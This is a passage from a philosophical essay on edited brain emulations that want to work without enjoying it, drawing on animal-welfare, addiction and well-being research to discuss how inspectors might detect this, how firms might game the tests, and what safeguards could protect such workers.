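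Competition therefore seems likely to protect some enjoyment among researchers, designers and trainees, but much less among the short-lived copies that do most of the work in Hanson's scenario. Where enjoyment doesn't affect output, however, a firm would have little reason to resist adding it once someone had found out how. A modest subsidy, or customers who preferred to buy from contented workers, might persuade the firm to do so, provided someone outside the firm could check what the workers felt.

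## How to detect a worker who wants without liking

An inspector couldn't tell whether emulated workers enjoyed their jobs from how much they produced, how long they worked, which tasks they chose or what they gave up to keep working. Strong wanting can produce all of this behavior without enjoyment. In Peciña and colleagues' experiment, high-dopamine mice ran more eagerly for sugar than other mice did, but didn't like it more.

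### Choices and prices

Animal-welfare scientists face much the same problem, since they can't ask a pig whether it likes its pen. Many instead give the animal a choice, or see how hard it will work for something. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough give the usual reason for trusting such tests, which is that human feelings serve to motivate behaviour, so if other animals are similar, measuring what they prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure. In a four-year study of mink, they looked at how the animals cut back on an activity as it takes more work. This gives several measures of how much the activity matters to an animal, including the most work it will do for it.

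An inspector could easily do the same with an emulated worker, by raising the amount of pay or free time the worker must give up for another hour on the task. But a motivation edit would distort the result. In the earlier example, a κ of 3 gave work a pull of 10 and rest a pull of 9, so the worker would have given up as much as 1 unit to keep working, even though an hour of rest was worth more to them.

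*Wanting, liking and welfare* (Gygax, 2017) separates the wants that drive an animal to act from its liking or disliking of the outcome. In Gygax's model, the pleasure an animal expects strongly affects how it values its options, so an inspector can infer something about what an ordinary animal likes from its choices. An edit that directly raised a worker's wanting would weaken this link, and the inspector could infer less from the worker's choices than from an ordinary animal's.

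Even in an unedited mind, approaching something is not a reliable sign of a good feeling. Carranza-Pinedo (2024) notes in *Rethinking core affect* that some animals approach possible predators to inspect them, and that a tendency to take risks often goes with anxiety and aggression.

An animal's choices also depend on what else it has in its life. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, describes research from the 1960s that found rats were highly motivated to get opioids. Later experiments found that rats avoided the same drugs if they lived in varied surroundings with other rats. Similarly, an emulated worker with no friends and an empty virtual room might choose to process invoices for 16 hours a day because it has little else to do. An inspector wouldn't learn much from that choice without offering the worker a decent alternative and time to get used to it.

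Preference tests can also miss things that are good for an animal. Pigs in one study made no special effort to reach a rubber mat, although earlier work had found that such mats keep pigs more comfortable. Franks also points out that some questions are much easier to put to an animal than others. A researcher can find out whether a zebrafish wants to eat bloodworms by offering it some, but can hardly ask whether it wants to be healthy. Similarly, it might be easy to test whether a worker wants to close one more ticket, but hard to test whether they want to be someone who closes tickets all day.

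Some tests don't require the animal to work for anything. Researchers give it an experience in one place and later measure how long it stays there once the experience is no longer available. An inspector could let an emulation work in one virtual room and relax in another, then see where it went on a day off. But this test would probably fail for the same reason as the others. Warlow and colleagues' rats worked to hear a sound they associated with the shock rod, though they had no obvious reason to like the sound.

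Another option is to measure mood. In the judgment bias test, which Carranza-Pinedo explains, animals learn that one tone means a reward and another means something unpleasant, such as a burst of noise. Researchers then play tones in between. Animals that have lived in unpredictable housing, which probably puts them in a worse mood, more often treat these tones as signs of something unpleasant. The test has worked in a range of species, but it still relies on approach and avoidance. Extra wanting might make a driven worker respond to any hint of a reward and so look optimistic without being any happier.

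Choices are still useful evidence. Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, consider such tests powerful if researchers interpret them carefully and combine them with other measures of welfare. An edited worker's choices are a good measure of wanting, but the inspector needs another measure for liking.

Researchers who study people can ask about liking directly, but they don't always distinguish it from wanting. In 2016 Eva Pool and colleagues reviewed how human studies measure the two and how they confuse them. For example, someone who sees a picture of chocolate and rates how pleasant it would taste is predicting their enjoyment. They may want the chocolate more than the prediction suggests, and they may not enjoy it when they get it.

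### Asking the worker

"Do you like your job?" is a poor question for the same reason, because a worker could answer based on how much they want to get back to it. An inspector would do better to ask how pleasant the worker expects the next hour to be, then ask how pleasant it is halfway through and how pleasant it was once it's over. It would also help to ask how much the worker wants to carry on. Someone who repeatedly reported a strong desire to carry on but little pleasure in the hour itself would be a likely case of wanting without liking.

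Each kind of answer can mislead the inspector. A worker with a higher κ might accurately predict a dull hour, but extra dopamine might also raise the worker's expectations, as L-dopa did for the volunteers who imagined holidays. A worker who looks forward to the job may therefore not enjoy it, so the inspector should compare what the worker expected with what they report after starting.

Asking a worker how it feels during a task interrupts the work. The interruption might irritate a driven worker, as it did the patients whose families stopped them sorting things, and an absorbed worker might not have been paying attention to any feeling. The inspector could instead pause a copy and question it while the original kept working.

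Workers' memories may be even less useful. At the end of a shift, a worker may report relief at having finished or pride in the result. They may also call the shift good because it was worthwhile, as a nurse might after a miserable night on a ward, but that answer reflects a cognitive desire and is weak evidence of pleasure.

Researchers often describe an animal's feelings by how pleasant and how arousing they are. Carranza-Pinedo would add the animal's sense of control over its behaviour. It could therefore be useful to ask workers whether they feel able to stop, as well as whether they are enjoying themselves.

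A more basic difficulty is that people don't always know what is influencing them. *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to see. Thirsty people then drank more of a sweet drink after a happy face and less after an angry one, but the faces did not change how they said they felt.

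### Working for a dose that felt like nothing

Marian Fischman's research on cocaine provides the most striking evidence that self-report can fail. *Testing for Abuse Liability of Drugs in Humans* (Fischman and Mello, 1989) describes the method. Healthy volunteers who had used cocaine before took part in daily sessions for two weeks, in which they chose between two touch plates. In many sessions, one plate earned an intravenous injection of 4, 8, 16 or 32 milligrams of cocaine, and the other earned an injection of salt water. In other sessions, both plates earned cocaine, but in different doses.

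Nobody told the volunteers which plate was which. The plates stayed the same throughout a session but could swap between days. A volunteer's first tap committed them to that plate, and they then had to tap it between 10 and 200 times to earn the injection. They regularly filled in questionnaires about their mood and how high they felt, and the researchers monitored their hearts.

The volunteers reliably chose even the 4-milligram dose over salt water, including when each injection took 200 taps. They also chose 8 milligrams over 4. But the questionnaires and the heart and blood pressure readings showed no corresponding differences.

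Fischman and Richard Foltin published a later version in 1992. Its volunteers were the cocaine users mentioned earlier. Robinson and Berridge say these users favoured the cocaine button while insisting that both buttons delivered placebo.

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, found something similar with a different drug. Five people who had formerly injected heroin could earn one injection each weekday by pressing a lever 3,000 times. They stopped working for a placebo, but four of the five kept working for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, even though they reported that it felt no different from the placebo. They said they liked the drug only at the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

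Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as wanting without either conscious desire or conscious pleasure. This may be right, but the questionnaires could have missed a faint effect. Fischman's work with procaine, a local anaesthetic, gives some reason to think so. At 48 milligrams, procaine produced no clear change on the standard questionnaires, yet volunteers identified it as cocaine and chose it over salt water at least three-quarters of the time. They had evidently noticed something the questionnaires didn't measure. The low-dose cocaine result is harder to explain this way, since those volunteers said they were getting placebo. But the dose might still have produced a little liking that they were unaware of. Anselme and Robinson also caution that nobody has yet shown a full separation, in which the conscious and unconscious processes can each change without the other.

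The study suggests that even honest workers may be wrong about what they want. A worker might sincerely say that they have no special interest in one client's tickets and that they divide their time evenly, while the log shows that they keep going back to that client. The inspector should rely on the log to judge what the worker wants, but would still not know whether the worker likes working on those tickets.

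The larger doses of cocaine produced another mismatch. When volunteers took 16 or 32 milligrams repeatedly, their scores on a scale of drug-induced euphoria rose for the first few injections and then fell, while their blood levels of cocaine kept rising. One woman chose 32 milligrams at all six opportunities. Her euphoria score reached 13 out of 16 just before the third injection but had dropped to 8 by the end of the session. Similarly, an inspector might get a much happier answer from a worker in the first hour of a shift than in the tenth.

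People's reports of wanting can be misleading too. In another of Fischman's studies, seven volunteers took the antidepressant desipramine for several weeks. Beforehand, they rated the statement "I want cocaine" close to the maximum of 100. On desipramine their ratings were much lower, but they still requested about six of the seven injections on offer. An edit might likewise stop a worker from complaining of cravings without changing what they do.

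### Measuring the brain directly

An inspector of emulations would have an advantage over neuroscientists, because software can record every simulated signal without surgery. The inspector could compare activity in the mesolimbic dopamine pathway with activity in the hedonic hotspots. It would be a cause for concern if a worker's dopamine rose sharply at the sight of a task but the hotspots showed little activity during and after the work.

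Both readings are hard to interpret, however. Dopamine neurons take part in learning and perhaps in judging effort, so their activity doesn't measure wanting alone. Since the same opioid signal can raise or lower liking depending on the site, the inspector would need an accurate map of the hotspots in that particular worker's brain. Researchers have only a rough idea of where these hotspots are in people.

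Even if one signal always rose when a programmer enjoyed fixing a bug, the signal might not cause the enjoyment. The recordings from dopamine neurons have the same limitation. In an emulation, the inspector could switch the signal off in one copy and turn it up in another, then compare how much each copy seemed to enjoy the work. This would be a far better experiment than any possible in people today.

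The inspector would still have to judge whether the copies "seemed to enjoy" something by their reports, faces or behaviour, the same outward signs that caused the problem. No one has a validated measure of felt pleasure that doesn't rely on them. An inspector could start with easy cases, such as a hungry person eating a favourite meal, and look for a pattern of brain activity that always accompanies them. But a pattern found in unedited brains might mean something different after an edit, because the edit changes how parts of the reward system relate to one another.

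Gygax doubts that brain research can currently give a detailed general theory of how animals control their behaviour, and recommends that scientists also study wanting and liking in circumstances that matter to the animal. They should also compare how the two develop within and across species, Gygax suggests. The equivalent for emulated workers would be to watch them during ordinary work and leisure as well as in a testing room.

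### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Even a perfect reading of an emulation's signals would not settle whether it feels anything. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a strategy, called Access, Monitor, Prevent, to deal with this problem and keep digital minds from suffering.

The access step uses an argument from David Chalmers. Imagine scientists replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. Suppose the finished silicon brain sees the apple as green. The colour must have changed somewhere along the way, so the scientists could make the person's experience flip between red and green by switching back and forth between two nearby stages. But since every part still does the same job, the person would keep saying that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss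 such a large change. They conclude that the silicon brain must have much the same experiences as the original.

Under this proposal, developers may create an advanced digital system only if a gradual series of this kind could connect it to a normally functioning human. Nobody has to carry out the replacement, and the human need not exist. The developers must then monitor the system's functional states, meaning the roles its internal states play in producing its behaviour, and prevent it from entering any state that marks suffering in a human.

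This strategy requires the emulation to match a human brain down to whatever level of detail determines what it can do. Someone also has to monitor the emulation while it runs and know which states go with suffering. Full protection would require every developer to take part, though Saad and Bradley think partial adoption could still reduce the risk. They consider brain emulation especially well suited to the strategy because an emulation copies human functions by design.

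A motivation edit might undo this advantage. Saad and Bradley count humans as functioning normally only if they are free of drugs, psychiatric disorders and technological changes to their minds. A mildly edited worker might still match some possible person born with a lot of drive, and so pass the access test, but a heavily edited one might match only a person on stimulants or with a sensitized dopamine system, and so fail. A regulator who followed the proposal strictly could therefore ban heavy edits without finding out how any worker felt.

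For workers who passed, the strategy of monitoring for suffering would not be enough, because a worker who wants without liking might feel flat rather than distressed. The monitors would also have to look for missing enjoyment. They would need to know what a human in the same state feels, and the cocaine studies make it hard to be confident about that. Chalmers's argument is most persuasive for vivid differences, like the one between red and green, but people might well fail to notice the slow loss of a mild pleasure.

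### Testing how faithful an emulation is

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose more practical checks. They would test the simulated network's activity and the emulated person's skills in many areas. These tests would measure the emulation's fidelity, which they define as how closely its behaviour matches that of the original person or of a typical brain.

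Higher-fidelity emulations cost more. Halving a simulation's time steps, for example, usually makes it more accurate but roughly doubles the computing needed. Linssen and Koene expect companies to make different compromises, and they want legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of tests. They warn that some biological processes could have effects that are very hard to detect in behaviour without specific tests.

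Liking could be one of these effects. A company might simplify the small sites and chemical signals that produce pleasure, find that its emulations still passed every test of memory and reasoning, and sell them. These workers might then lack enjoyment even though nobody had edited their motivation. Companies competing to offer good test results at a low price would have a reason to spend less on whatever the tests didn't measure.

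A standard set of tests could help detect wanting without liking if it measured enjoyment. The testers could record how much the original person says they enjoy a favourite meal, a piece of music and an afternoon of their usual work, and how much of each they choose. They could then repeat the tests on the new emulation and after every edit. Without this record, an inspector who found that a worker got little pleasure from working on invoices wouldn't know whether an edit was to blame.

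### Tests that copying makes possible

Copying an emulation allows experiments that nobody can do on a living person. The experiments below are extrapolated from research on animals and people, and no one has tried them on an emulation. If emulations have feelings, the experiments also raise a moral problem, because some of the copies would suffer.

An inspector could copy an unedited worker several times, set κ to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 in each copy, and give them all the same day's work. If copies with a higher κ worked longer hours while every measure of liking stayed level, the edit would be increasing wanting alone. Differences in personality could not explain the result, because the copies would start out identical. The inspector should still run several copies at each setting to allow for chance. If the worker had already been edited, the inspector could lower κ in steps instead.

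**One copy could work while another rests.** The two could then compare how the same hour felt, whereas a person can never find out how an hour would have felt if they had spent it differently. If the resting copy had the better hour, but the worker would still have chosen to work, then the worker wanted the less pleasant option. However, a driven copy might spend its rest craving work. Its hour would then be unpleasant, and the inspector might wrongly conclude that work was good for it. A fairer comparison would keep the resting copy away from reminders of work, or include another resting copy with κ set back to 1.

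The inspector could undo the edit in a copy without changing its memories, then ask whether it was glad to have done the work. A "no" would be strong evidence of a problem. But lingering sensitization or withdrawal could distort the answer, and a "yes" might only mean that the copy valued the pay or the results. A copy from before the edit would avoid some of these problems, but it would have no memory of how the work felt.

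The inspector could make the reward worthless by telling the worker that the client had cancelled and nobody would ever read the report. A worker who carried on might be acting out of habit, or might enjoy writing for its own sake. But many driven workers would probably stop, as Yin and colleagues' high-dopamine mice tended to do once they were full. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* reports that when people with cocaine addiction choose between cocaine and money, their choice depends on the dose they expect. So this tests for habit, and a worker could pass it while wanting the job far more than they liked it.

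A more informative version would remove only the pleasure, by blocking the hotspots in one copy and checking whether its reports changed. If the copy found its work no duller than before, the worker probably took little pleasure in it to begin with. Either way, the copy might keep working the same hours at first, because its desire to work depends on what it has learned to expect from the work.

**Increasing the sacrifice.** The inspector could make the worker give up more for each extra hour of work and see when the worker stopped. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster similarly offered opioid users an alternative to morphine. When they raised its value to $2 for each round of work, the participants worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working, but not for the highest. This is a good way to measure how strong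 a desire is, but it can't show whether the desire comes with pleasure, since people tend to both want and like a high dose more.

Effort is especially hard to interpret. Animals of many species will work for food even when they could get the same food without working, which Franks calls contrafreeloading. A worker who chose the harder of two ways to do a job might be driven, or might just like a challenge.

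### Three workers compared

An invented example shows how these tests could fit together. Suppose an hour of rest is worth 3 to each of three workers, and the effort of an hour of work always subtracts 2. The eager worker gets 6 from the hour of work before effort is subtracted, and has no edit, so κ is 1. The driven worker gets only 4, but an edit has raised κ to 3. The apathetic worker would get 6, but has a κ of 0.5.

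As in the earlier example, κ multiplies benefits but not effort. The eager worker feels a pull of 4 towards work and 3 towards rest, the driven worker 10 and 9, and the apathetic worker 1 and 1.5. So the eager and driven workers work, and the apathetic one rests. The table assumes that the edits have not changed what the workers expect, what they say, or how bad effort feels.

| Test | Eager worker | Driven worker | Apathetic worker |
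|---|---|---|---|
| Watch what they choose | Works | Works | Rests |
| Find the most they will pay to work | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Ask how pleasant an hour of work is | 4 | 2 | 4, once they have started |
| Compare a working copy with a resting one | Work is better, 4 to 3 | Rest is better, 3 to 2, unless craving spoils it | Work is better, 4 to 3 |
| Set κ to 1 | Keeps working | Rests | Starts working |
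| Remove any edit and ask about past hours | Probably glad | Probably regrets them | Probably wishes they had worked more |
| Make the result worthless | Stops, or carries on for fun | Probably stops | Still rests |
| Add a cost of 2 to each hour | Rests | Rests | Still rests |

An inspector cannot tell the eager worker from the driven one by watching only what they choose or what they will pay. The inspector can tell them apart by asking about the hour itself, comparing copies or resetting κ. Resetting κ is the most useful test because it gives a different pattern for each worker and does not rely on anyone describing a feeling. But it works only if the inspector knows the normal setting, and a worker who was naturally driven or apathetic might have no earlier setting to go back to.

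Franks describes a similar problem with rats. Some rats worked much harder than others to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat, and these rats were also the least stressed. The others might have been content in the light or coping badly, and there was no way to tell which from what they wanted. An inspector who met a worker with little interest in the job would likewise have to decide whether to respect the lack of interest or treat it.

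The table also leaves out a worker who loves the job and has a κ of 3. This worker would get 4 from an hour of work and would pass every test of liking. Suppose an old friend offers to visit, and an hour with the friend is worth 5 and takes no effort. The visit has a pull of 15, but work has a pull of 16, so the worker turns the friend away. With κ at 1, they would have chosen the visit. A check for enjoyment alone would miss this, so the inspector should also find out whether the worker can leave the job for something better.

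### How an employer could edit a worker to pass

Once a firm needed a good result to stay in business, it would have a reason to edit workers to pass the test, and it might do so without meaning to cheat. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 edits, none of which increases enjoyment, and the test wrongly passes 2% of them. About 20 edits will pass by chance. If the firm keeps those and discards the rest, its whole workforce could be certified as enjoying their work without enjoying it any more than before.

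Workers' answers would be the easiest evidence for a firm to change. It could select copies that described their work warmly, or weaken whatever leads a worker to notice boredom. Brain readings would be harder to fake, but the firm could stimulate the monitored sites while cutting the connections through which they normally affect the rest of the brain. To catch this, an inspector would have to raise and lower activity at those sites in a copy of the worker and check that the copy's reports and behaviour changed as they should.

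The firm could also evade the κ test by editing what the worker expects. Suppose it leaves the driven worker's κ at 1 but makes them expect 8 from the work instead of the 4 they actually get. The pull of work is then 6, against 3 for rest, so the worker keeps working and passes the test. The hour is still worth only 2 to them. An ordinary worker would gradually learn that the job was disappointing, but a copy that existed for only an hour might never find out. The inspector could detect this edit by asking the worker how good the next hour will be and comparing the answer with how good they say it is midway through.

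Tests that compare a worker with an earlier version depend on having the right version. A firm might present a copy it had already edited as the original. It would be safer for an outside body to store a copy before the firm made any changes, along with the results of any enjoyment tests run alongside Linssen and Koene's fidelity checks.

A firm could also keep a few contented copies to show inspectors, so inspectors would have to choose, without warning, from the copies that were actually running. If 5% of a large workforce had a hidden edit, a random sample of 60 workers would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors would still need a test that could detect the edit, and they would need to run it on their own hardware in case the firm's software switched the edit off whenever a test began.

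Each extra check would make cheating more expensive. A firm might be able to fake a worker's reports, brain activity, response to a lower κ and comparison with a resting copy, but it would have to make them all agree. If there were by then a reliable way to increase liking, giving the workers some real enjoyment might be a cheaper way to pass.

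## Whether wanting without liking harms the worker

Proof that an edited worker wanted to work but got no pleasure from it would not show that the edit had harmed the worker. Whether it did depends partly on what makes a life go well, and on whether an emulation's life can go well or badly at all. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively holds that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. If such an emulation would not be conscious, an edit probably can't harm the worker.

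### Three versions of the harm

Suppose an emulated clerk checks invoices and takes no pleasure in it. The clerk is awake for 16 hours a day, works for eight of them, spends four with friends and idles for four. Each hour with friends is worth 3 in pleasure (an invented number), and the other hours are worth nothing. An edit then makes the clerk work longer. The day could turn out in three ways, depending on which hours the work replaces and how the clerk feels about interruptions.

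| | Hours at work | Hours with friends | Idle hours | Distress | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Pleasure unchanged | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Better activities crowded out | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active distress | 16 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The clerk has as much pleasure as before if the extra work replaces only idle time. But if it replaces time with friends, the clerk loses everything that made the day pleasant, even though the employer could truthfully say that the edit had not made the job less enjoyable.

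Distress would probably come and go. Carruthers notes that people feel bad when something blocks their goals, and also when they hold back an urge, because self-control takes effort. The clerk would therefore suffer most when the queue of invoices ran out or when trying to rest. An employer could prevent much of this distress by keeping the queue full, but then the clerk would never see any friends. Mandatory breaks might make the clerk feel worse at first, even if they led to a better life.

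### If well-being means getting what one wants

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes theories on which only happiness matters, theories on which people do well by getting what they want, and "objective list" theories, on which some things are good for people whether they want them or not. If only happiness matters, the edit does no harm in the table's case where pleasure is unchanged, and harms the clerk in the other two. An objective list theorist might see some good in joyless work that developed the clerk's abilities, but Parfit's examples of things that are bad for people include manipulation and loss of liberty.

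Desire theories have more trouble with the clerk, because the edit creates a strong desire and the job satisfies it all day. The philosopher Chris Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good. If the pull of a task measures the strength of the desire for it, this principle has an absurd result. The pull of an hour's work in the earlier example was 4κ − 2, so raising κ from 1 to 100 would increase the benefit of that hour from 2 to 398 without changing how it felt.

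Parfit makes a similar objection with an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and every morning afterwards you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, you have all the drug you will ever need, and the injections feel neither good nor bad. If every satisfied desire benefits you according to its strength, the person who addicted you has made you better off, which Parfit finds implausible.

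Parfit argues that a desire theorist can't ignore every desire that people would rather not have. Someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop and would rather not have that desire, since they would then not be in agony. A theory that ignored the desire would imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. Parfit instead counts only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer not to be addicted, and this outweighs any number of morning cravings. On this view, the edit harms the clerk if the clerk would prefer a life without the drive, even if the edit doesn't reduce their pleasure.

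*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) offers a different solution, based on two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them, meaning that it appeals to them and they feel some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is longing for a walk in the country when a depressed acquaintance sends a note saying he needs company. Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. He wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk attracts him. Heathwood argues that people benefit only from getting what genuinely attracts them.

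Heathwood applies this to Radio Man, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about doing so. Turning on a radio does him no good. If the clerk feels the same way about checking invoices, doing it does the clerk no good, however strong the drive. Losing time with friends would still harm the clerk, who is attracted to seeing them.

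Wanting in Berridge's sense doesn't clearly belong on either side of this distinction. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button that they believed delivered nothing resembled Radio Man. But a vivid craving makes its object attractive, and Heathwood counts cravings as genuine attractions. In one of Heathwood's examples, a smoker spends a month resisting cigarettes. He always does what he has chosen to do, but he has a bad month because cigarettes appeal to him and not smoking doesn't. If the clerk craves the next invoice in the same way, Heathwood's theory seems to imply that checking it does the clerk some good. Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about Parfit's drug, which is that the addiction would be more like a new hobby if the drug really appealed to the addict and had no side effects or opportunity costs.

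Heathwood holds another view that might avoid this result, though the argument about well-being does not depend on it. On this view, anyone who is genuinely attracted to something while believing that it is happening takes pleasure in it. The clerk takes no pleasure in checking invoices, so the clerk can't be genuinely attracted to checking them and must be attracted to something else, such as a feeling of satisfaction at the end. Heathwood discusses someone who takes a drug for a feeling that never comes, and concludes that nothing has gone well for them. The same would be true of a clerk who kept working for a satisfaction that never came. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the rats that kept chewing the shock rod, because they seemed strongly attracted to it even while it was hurting them. Heathwood would have to say that this attraction was not genuine, and it is unclear how anyone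 could check.

However, those who count every satisfied desire have a good reply. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a theory of this kind, on which even artificially aroused desires can count. They could say that satisfying the clerk's urge to work is good in itself but may prevent the clerk from satisfying many other desires, such as seeing friends, having a pleasant evening or being able to stop. If these matter more in total, the edit has harmed the clerk. If the clerk has lost nothing else, they have only gained an unusual interest. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that satisfying even a desire to count blades of grass can make someone's life better, as long as they can explain to others what attracts them to it. A clerk who saw nothing attractive in invoices would fail this test.

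This reply can explain why crowding out and distress are bad for the clerk, but only while the clerk's other desires are strong enough to compete with the urge to work. If a firm kept raising κ for work, that urge would eventually outweigh everything the clerk had lost. A defender could avoid this result by measuring a desire's strength by something other than its pull on behaviour, but that would mean accepting much of Heathwood's later position.

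### If pleasure is a perception of value

For Carruthers, liking something means perceiving it as good, though not necessarily thinking of it as good in words. *Pleasure and Desire* says that when people desire something in the ordinary, felt way, they imagine it and the image has pleasure built into it. The urge to act is a separate component. In this sense the clerk has an urge to check invoices but does not desire to, because checking them doesn't seem good to the clerk beforehand or at the time. Carruthers (2025) points out in *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire* that people use "desire" both for feelings of this kind and for goals, so everyday speech hides the difference.

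An unpublished paper, *Liking versus Wanting*, describes its author playing solitaire as a break from writing, deciding to stop, and then starting another game. By this point the author is bored and does not expect to enjoy even winning. The paper suggests that a cue can directly create a goal of this kind because it once signalled something rewarding. This can't be the whole explanation, since the salt-deprived rats responded to a cue for a taste they had always disliked. But it helps explain why people can make elaborate plans to get something they see no good in, and become upset when they fail.

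Carruthers's theory is about feelings, so it doesn't directly settle what is good for the clerk. But it suggests that the fault may lie in the drive rather than the lack of pleasure, because the clerk may be right to see nothing good in checking invoices. If the firm raised liking to match wanting, the clerk would enjoy the work but see more value in it than it has. That would matter little if only happiness counts, but more if a good life requires seeing things accurately. However, Carruthers means adaptive value, which depends on what helped a creature's ancestors survive and reproduce, and an emulation may have little reason to care whether its pleasures track that.

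Carruthers also points out that making progress towards a goal normally feels good, which is a reason to doubt that the clerk could be entirely joyless. If this is still true after the edit, each finished invoice should bring a little pleasure. The harm would then be milder than the table suggests, unless the edit also weakened liking.

### A worker who wants to stop and a worker who doesn't

Wanting can conflict with cognitive desire, the considered wish for what one judges good. Two clerks might process invoices with the same drive and the same lack of pleasure. One decides every day to stop at six but is usually still working at ten. The other approves of the drive because the invoices belong to a charity that treats malaria.

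On Parfit's view, the reluctant clerk is clearly worse off than the willing one, because only the reluctant clerk would prefer a different life. Parfit mentions that Freud, near death, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. If preferences determine which state of mind is better for someone, thinking in torment was better for Freud. The willing clerk might likewise be better off doing useful, joyless work than having a pleasant evening.

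But people can stand by a choice that makes them worse off. Heathwood imagines someone who gives a friend the last slice of pizza, craves it all evening and still wouldn't change the decision. Heathwood argues that this was a sacrifice unless the person was keen for the friend to have the slice, rather than just accepting a principle about selflessness. The willing clerk, too, could be making a sacrifice if they approved of the charity's work without being moved by it. A clerk who was moved by it would probably take some pleasure in its success, and so would not be a pure case of wanting without liking.

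The reluctant clerk either gives in to the drive and loses the evening, or resists it and has an evening like those in the smoker's month. The firm could remove this conflict with a second edit that made the clerk approve of the drive. The clerk would then feel less torn and stop complaining, but would still lose the time with friends.

### Consent and endorsement

A person might consent to a motivation edit. In one respect, they could be better informed than a patient consenting to a new drug, because a copy of them could try the edit first and report back. But if wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, as Shulman expects, a person who refused might be unable to afford to keep running. And even if 999 out of 1,000 people refused, a firm could make all its workers from copies of the one who accepted. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into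 an "enormous exploited underclass", and that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds in such a case.

Consent can affect whether the firm has wronged the worker. On Parfit's view, it is also some evidence about what the worker globally prefers. But consent doesn't give the clerk any pleasure or bring back lost friends, and the person who consented may have misjudged what the edited life would be like.

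A worker's refusal to be edited may deserve more weight than a worker's consent. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career and loved ones but give them greater well-being over their lifetime. It argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would rather keep what they care about now. If so, a firm couldn't justify editing an unwilling worker on the grounds that they would be more satisfied afterwards.

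An emulation's endorsement of an edit to its mind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit may have caused the endorsement. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation called Emma, whose developers adjust her mind until she deeply holds the values they want and those values feel authentic to her. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values. Emma would no doubt endorse them, but her endorsement would be little evidence that they were good for her. Bostrom and Shulman add that people who change their own motives may overlook the drawbacks, and that the new motives may then keep them from wanting to change back. They also think that developers should try not to create minds that would probably be very unhappy, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

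Parfit describes a related difficulty. Someone choosing between a party and an evening with *King Lear* might be glad afterwards whichever they chose. The two evenings can't each be better than the other, so Parfit suggests comparing how glad the person would be after each. This is sensible for ordinary evenings, but an editor could also change how glad an emulated worker felt.

A worker's approval of the edit still carries some weight. Upbringing and genes shape everyone's values, and Bostrom and Shulman don't think that giving a digital mind particular motives is generally wrong. Approval is stronger evidence if the edit left the worker's ability to reflect intact and they have recently lived without the edit. Regret is usually stronger evidence than approval, because most edits that strengthen a drive would also make the worker more inclined to defend it.

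### Why the worker might never quit

How well the option to leave protects a worker depends on what leaving involves. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests an "escape hatch" that would let emulations choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. This might help someone in agony on the endless treadmill, but the clerk's life, though flat and narrow, is probably not worse than death. The clerk needs to be able to resign and go on living, which requires hardware that someone else will pay for.

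Even then, an edit could stop the worker from leaving. In the full version of the κ model, the gain multiplies only the reward immediately ahead. For the clerk, that is always another invoice, while most of the benefits of quitting come later. A high κ would therefore bias the worker towards staying, even if it applied equally to every kind of reward. The bias would be stronger if the firm raised κ only for work. The clerk could sincerely decide in the morning to resign and then spend the day on invoices.

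Quitting is easier than resisting daily urges in one way, because it has to succeed only once. Suppose a worker who wants to leave has a 1% chance of resigning each day, independently of other days. If resignation takes effect immediately and can't be reversed, there is a 97% chance that the worker will be gone within a year. But if the firm requires the worker to confirm the decision every day for 30 days, and the worker has a 90% chance of doing so each day, only about 4% of attempts will succeed, so a notice period that seemed reasonable could make the right to quit almost useless.

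The option to leave immediately would not help workers if the firm had also edited their cognitive desires, because they would not wish to leave. It could make matters worse, because the firm could cite the lack of resignations as proof that its workers were content.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the edited worker

Besides the escape hatch, Bostrom recommends ensuring that somebody could intervene if things went badly. This could be an unedited copy of the worker. Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. A saved copy of the clerk would have the clerk's original values and no amplified drive to protect. It could also see that the edited clerk no longer met any friends, which the edited clerk might not mind.

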